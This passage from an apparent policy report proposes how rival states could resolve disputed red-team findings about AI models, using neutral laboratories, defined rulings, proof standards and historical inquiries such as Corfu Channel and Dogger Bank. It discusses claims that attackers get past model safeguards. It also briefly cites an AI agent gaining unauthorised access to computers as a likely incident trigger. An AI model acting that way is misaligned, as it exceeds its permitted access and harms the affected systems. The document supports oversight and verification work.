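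China's counterpart is the network CnAISDA. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which covers Chinese organisations doing similar work to the American and British institutes, says it describes most of CnAISDA's members. The strongest testers it describes are CAICT, which is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Shanghai AI Lab, whose benchmark covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Both have the skill to repeat the test, but Washington would not accept them as neutral, just as Beijing would not accept CAISI.

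A UN body would have the widest membership, but it would start without machines or staff. The Straits Times reports that in September, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risk and Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safety. It also reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wants minimum testing standards and certified auditors. At the conference where Gill spoke, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the new cybersecurity reality "cannot be turned over to the international institutions". China has been building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding members come mostly from the Global South, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). The United States is unlikely to trust that organization either.

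The OPCW qualifies laboratories from every political bloc by the same test and chooses among them case by case, rather than looking for a single neutral laboratory. A similar pool for AI would include CAISI, members of CnAISDA and laboratories in countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Its secretariat would never assign a laboratory to a dispute involving the laboratory's own state or that state's close allies. This rule would leave very few qualified laboratories for a dispute between China and the United States, so the pool would need more members from countries close to neither.

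The two governments could begin with the proficiency test, because neither has to trust the other's verdict. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) judge verification methods and shared protocols particularly suitable for cooperation, whereas joint work on weapons tests could leak secrets. A planted flaw can be harmless, such as a tendency to reveal a made-up password, so the test would show whether a laboratory is competent without teaching anyone about weapons.

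The US and China have an opening to arrange for a neutral laboratory to repeat disputed tests. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Their leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised more cooperation on AI, but they did not announce any tests.

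## Reaching a decision when the two states still disagree

Once the neutral laboratories have reported, or have failed to get access, other governments must decide whether to keep using B's model. A and B will interpret the same report differently. Setting a short list of possible rulings before the test stops them from arguing afterwards about what kind of result it was.

### Five possible rulings

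| Ruling | When it applies | What a government using the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and severe | The laboratories reproduce the attack, and the graders put the harm above the severity threshold | Stop sensitive uses until B repairs the model, or replace it |
| Confirmed but below the threshold | The laboratories reproduce the attack, but the harm falls short of the threshold | Tell users and give B time for a repair |
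| Not reproduced | A valid test took place and the attack produced too few successes | Impose no restrictions |
| Could not be tested | No valid test took place | Look at who or what prevented it |
| Unfounded | Evidence shows that the claim is wrong | Disregard the claim and ask A to withdraw it |

"Not reproduced" and "unfounded" need different evidence, though a host will want to present the first as the second. "Not reproduced" means that A failed to prove its case. "Unfounded" needs proof against A, such as evidence that the logged outputs don't fit the published weights or that A bought access from a reseller serving a different model. The panel should also say whether A made an honest mistake or invented the evidence, because a state that fears being called a liar over a mistake will stop reporting.

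A result of "could not be tested" needs a stated reason, such as that B refused access, no laboratory had enough chips, or the controls failed. If no reason were given, refusing access would always be B's safest choice.

Graders may also disagree about how severe a finding is. Governments could then take easy precautions in case it is severe, but withhold penalties in case it is not.

A ruling covers only the version the laboratories tested. If B could escape it by renaming the model, the ruling would last about a month, so B should have to show that the attack no longer works on the successor.

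### Who has to prove what

Courts generally expect whoever asserts a fact to prove it, and the same rule suits this dispute. A has to prove its finding, and B has to prove any claims of its own, such as that A altered its copy, that B has already fixed the weakness, or that its filters would have blocked the requests. If B only denies the finding, it has nothing to prove, but it should still have to hand over evidence that only it holds, such as the frozen copy.

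How strong the proof must be depends on what a government means to do with it. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, W the harm from acting on a false finding, and M the harm that acting on a true one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when

p > W / (W + M)

The harms in this table are invented, and only the ratio between them matters:

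| Response | W | M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask B for the frozen copy | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Warn hospitals and ministries | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ban the model from government use | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Impose trade sanctions on the developer | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response, not the severity of the accusation. The more dangerous the alleged behaviour, the less proof anyone should demand for warnings and other precautions, since M is larger. But once a government has stopped using the model, sanctions prevent little further harm, and wrongly imposed ones could start a trade war.

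International judges require stronger proof for more serious accusations. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, held that exceptionally grave charges need "fully conclusive" evidence. This makes sense for a court because its ruling is a heavy penalty. A panel that decides only whether an attack works can use a lower standard if it states how confident it is.

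### How evidence adds up

Each piece of evidence should change an outsider's belief according to how much likelier it is if the finding is true than if it is false. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true / chance of the evidence if false)

An official in a third country might start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that B's model behaves roughly as A claims, which gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. A has a motive to accuse B, so the official assumes that A would make the accusation 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The accusation therefore multiplies the odds by three, to 1.29, a probability of about 56 per cent.

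B then denies it. The official expects a denial 95 per cent of the time if the finding is true and 98 per cent if it is false, so the denial lowers the official's belief in the finding only from 56 to about 55 per cent. A report from B's own experts that they couldn't reproduce the result would have much the same effect. The answer "We have already fixed it" would raise the belief, because a host whose model never had the weakness would rarely claim to have fixed it. If B would give that answer 20 per cent of the time when the finding is true and 2 per cent when it is false, the belief would go from 56 to 93 per cent.

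Suppose a neutral laboratory then tests the finding, and that it would confirm a true finding 90 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. If it confirms the finding, the official's odds that the finding is true rise from 1.29 to 23, a probability of about 96 per cent. If it does not, the probability falls to about 12 per cent. The laboratory's result can change the official's belief this much because, unlike A and B, the laboratory might have reported either result.

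The conclusion depends on the assumptions, though less than one might expect:

| Changed assumption | After the accusation | After one neutral confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 96% |
| The official starts at 10% | 25% | 86% |
| The official starts at 5% | 14% | 74% |
| A would accuse B 90% of the time even if the finding were false | 30% | 89% |
| The laboratory confirms 20% of false findings | 56% | 85% |
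| One in five false accusations rests on a mistake that the laboratory would repeat | 56% | 84% |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. The 5 per cent error rate is too optimistic if the laboratory can inherit A's mistakes, such as a bad translation.

A friend of B who initially gives the finding a 5 per cent chance of being true may still doubt it after one confirmation, but reaches 98 per cent if a second laboratory, with its own graders and translators, also confirms it. Someone who starts at 70 per cent because they already distrust B reaches 99 per cent after the first confirmation.

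Nobody has measured how often states make false accusations about AI models, so the starting belief and the 30 per cent are guesses. Writing them down still helps, because A and B can then argue about specific numbers. The starting belief should be high if A claims only that someone can get past the model's safeguards, since testers have managed that with every leading model they have tried. It should be lower if A claims a particular success rate.

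### When the host refuses access

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and cut loose 22 mines. The dispute went to the ICJ.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, but the judges found the proof too weak for such a serious charge. In April 1949 they still ruled, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned ships.

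The judges held that controlling a territory neither proves that a state knows what happens there nor shifts the burden of proof. But the injured state often can't get direct proof from territory it does not control, so they allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on British cruisers there in May 1946. Naval experts whom the court sent to the coast reported that, in normal conditions, lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines.

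B's frozen copy is also evidence under one state's control. But Albania had let the court's experts onto its coast, so the judgment concerns evidence that was out of Britain's reach, not a refusal to cooperate. How much an outsider can infer from a refusal depends on what B refused, and the same arithmetic applies. Starting from the 56 per cent after A's accusation:

| What B refuses | Chance of refusal if the finding is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
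|---|---|---|---|
| To send its weights abroad | 95% | 90% | 58% |
| To allow a supervised test in its own data centre | 80% | 20% | 84% |

Refusing a test that leaves the weights where they are is harder to explain than refusing to send them, which means little. Under the invented standards above, 84 per cent would be enough to keep the model out of government offices but not to impose sanctions.

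Even then, B may have good reasons to refuse an inspection. Its data centre may hold customers' private data or unreleased models, and the test would show a rival which attack works. If B accepts one inspection it may have to accept many, and a claimant could make weak accusations just to get inspectors inside.

The ICJ has taken such reasons seriously. In the Corfu case it asked Britain for the orders under which its ships had sailed. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal that the ships' actions didn't already support. In the 2007 case Serbia withheld parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the court to hold this against Serbia. The judges declined, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh, who dissented, thought they had been too lenient with Serbia.

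A workable rule would count a refusal against B only after A has submitted a record that passes review and B has refused the least intrusive test that would answer the question. Even then, the panel should rule "could not be tested, because the host refused", and let each government decide how much that matters.

The Corfu judges relied on the mines that Britain's sweep turned up, but they also found that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. If one state broke into the other's servers to get its proof, a panel might similarly accept the proof and condemn the break-in. The Corfu judgment was also hard to enforce. The court awarded Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but Albania did not agree to a settlement until 1992.

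### The Dogger Bank commission

Britain and Russia came close to war in 1904 over a question of fact, and a commission of five admirals resolved it in about two months. On the night of 21 October the Russian Baltic Fleet, on its way to fight Japan, fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, sinking one and killing two fishermen. The Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, insisted that Japanese torpedo boats had been among the trawlers.

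France, which was Russia's ally and had just settled its colonial disputes with Britain, pressed both countries to hold an inquiry. The Hague Convention of 1899 had created the international commission of inquiry for this purpose. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each named an admiral, and those four chose a fifth from Austria-Hungary. The commission sat in Paris and heard witnesses from both sides.

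The commission reported in February 1905. All five admirals agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that Rozhestvensky had no justification for opening fire. The Russian member disagreed. The commission added that its findings did not discredit the admiral's military abilities or his humanity. Russia accepted the report and paid about £65,000 in compensation.

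A panel on a disputed AI finding could copy much of this. A and B would each name an expert and agree on the other three, and B's expert could dissent without blocking the ruling. The panel could also find that the model is dangerous without accusing anyone of bad faith, treating the developer as the admirals treated Rozhestvensky.

The Russians had reasons to accept the result that B may not have. They were losing to Japan and were in no position to fight Britain as well, and the tsar had already expressed regret. The incident was also over, so they only had to pay, whereas B's developer could go on losing customers for years.

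### Votes on blame

States find it harder to accept a ruling when their own diplomats vote on who is guilty. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. When the team blamed the Syrian government for a 2017 sarin attack, Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the finding. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn, and the team closed.

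In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury poisoning, Russia asked the OPCW's Executive Council to approve a joint British-Russian investigation. Six members voted for it, 15 against, and 17 abstained. That June the member states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that the treaty gave the organisation no such power.

The new OPCW team worked to the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", well below the standard of proof in a criminal court. In 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The 87 votes were 85 per cent of those cast, excluding abstentions, but only 45 per cent of the 193 members.

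The votes largely followed alliances, but all four laboratories that tested the Salisbury samples found the same agent. A panel on an AI finding should therefore settle only what the model did, under which conditions and how often, and leave penalties to governments. The drawback is that A's allies will then restrict the model and B's allies won't. That would probably happen after a vote too, and undecided governments would at least have a finding of fact that no diplomat had voted on.

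### A charge below the detection limit

Some accusations concern events too small for the available instruments. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden them by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied it and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own testing.

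Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), replied that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Later that month another US official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 from a station in Kazakhstan as evidence of an explosion. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from this data alone.

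The seismic formula that analysts later used for Soviet tests gives a rough idea of why the signal can't settle the matter. For a magnitude of 2.75,

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.005 kilotons

which is about 5 tonnes. The formula comes from a different site and much larger bombs, so this is only an order of magnitude. A test in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966 showed that a cavity can weaken the signal about 70 times, which would allow a yield of nearly 400 tonnes. So the signal could have come from a tiny blast in solid rock, a muffled nuclear test of the size DiNanno described, or a small earthquake.

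The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might settle such a question, but only once it is in force. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, so neither can demand an inspection. Under the scheme above, the ruling on the American charge would be "could not be tested".

Floyd gave the network's detection limit along with its negative result, and a laboratory that fails to reproduce an AI attack should do the same. If it reports "no successes in 200 attempts", it should add "this rules out success rates above 1.5 per cent". Otherwise, B will quote the result as proof that its model is safe.

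### The US–China channel after Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing have one venue where they could raise a disputed finding, and so far it barely exists. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue.

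Trump had limited ambitions for the talks. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this.

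Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The basic terms of the channel are also missing from what the two governments have published:

| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What does the channel cover? | "Incidents", without a definition |
| Who staffs it? | Not announced; Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the preparations |
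| When must a state send an alert? | No published threshold |
| What happens after an alert? | Not announced |
| How can one state challenge a finding about its model? | No published procedure |

The channel Bessent describes might not cover red-team findings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The host would then send the alert, whereas in a disputed finding the claimant raises the alarm about someone else's model.

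The rest of his message was less cooperative. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The channel has no agreed way for Beijing to answer such a charge.

Most of the experts' proposals concern accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger for an alert. He says both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He proposes that dedicated technical staff handle the alerts through existing safety institutes or new regulators. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,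 a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo's order of steps is sensible, but the first would take longest because the United States has no general federal law requiring such reports. A dispute procedure could come sooner because it can start from findings by the claimant's own testers.

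Other specialists ask what would make either side believe an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an AI agent's break-in was not a deliberate attack. This is the same problem as a disputed finding with the roles reversed, because the host admits the behaviour and the other state doubts its explanation. Logs and a neutral rerun could help in both cases. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis.

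The Standing Consultative Commission is an older example of what a dispute procedure could do. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1972, and their officials met there in private to discuss suspected breaches of their arms control treaties. In the 1970s American officials complained there about Soviet tests of an air-defence radar, and the tests stopped soon afterwards. The commission did much worse with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that it broke the treaty until 1989.

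A dispute procedure for AI models could begin with two rules. First, the claimant would send the model's version, a one-sentence claim and the hash of its record, without revealing the attack. Second, the host would have to respond within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, by naming the part of the claim it rejects and offering at least one way to test it. Neither state would have to share its technology or accept the other's verdict, and technical staff could handle most cases. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
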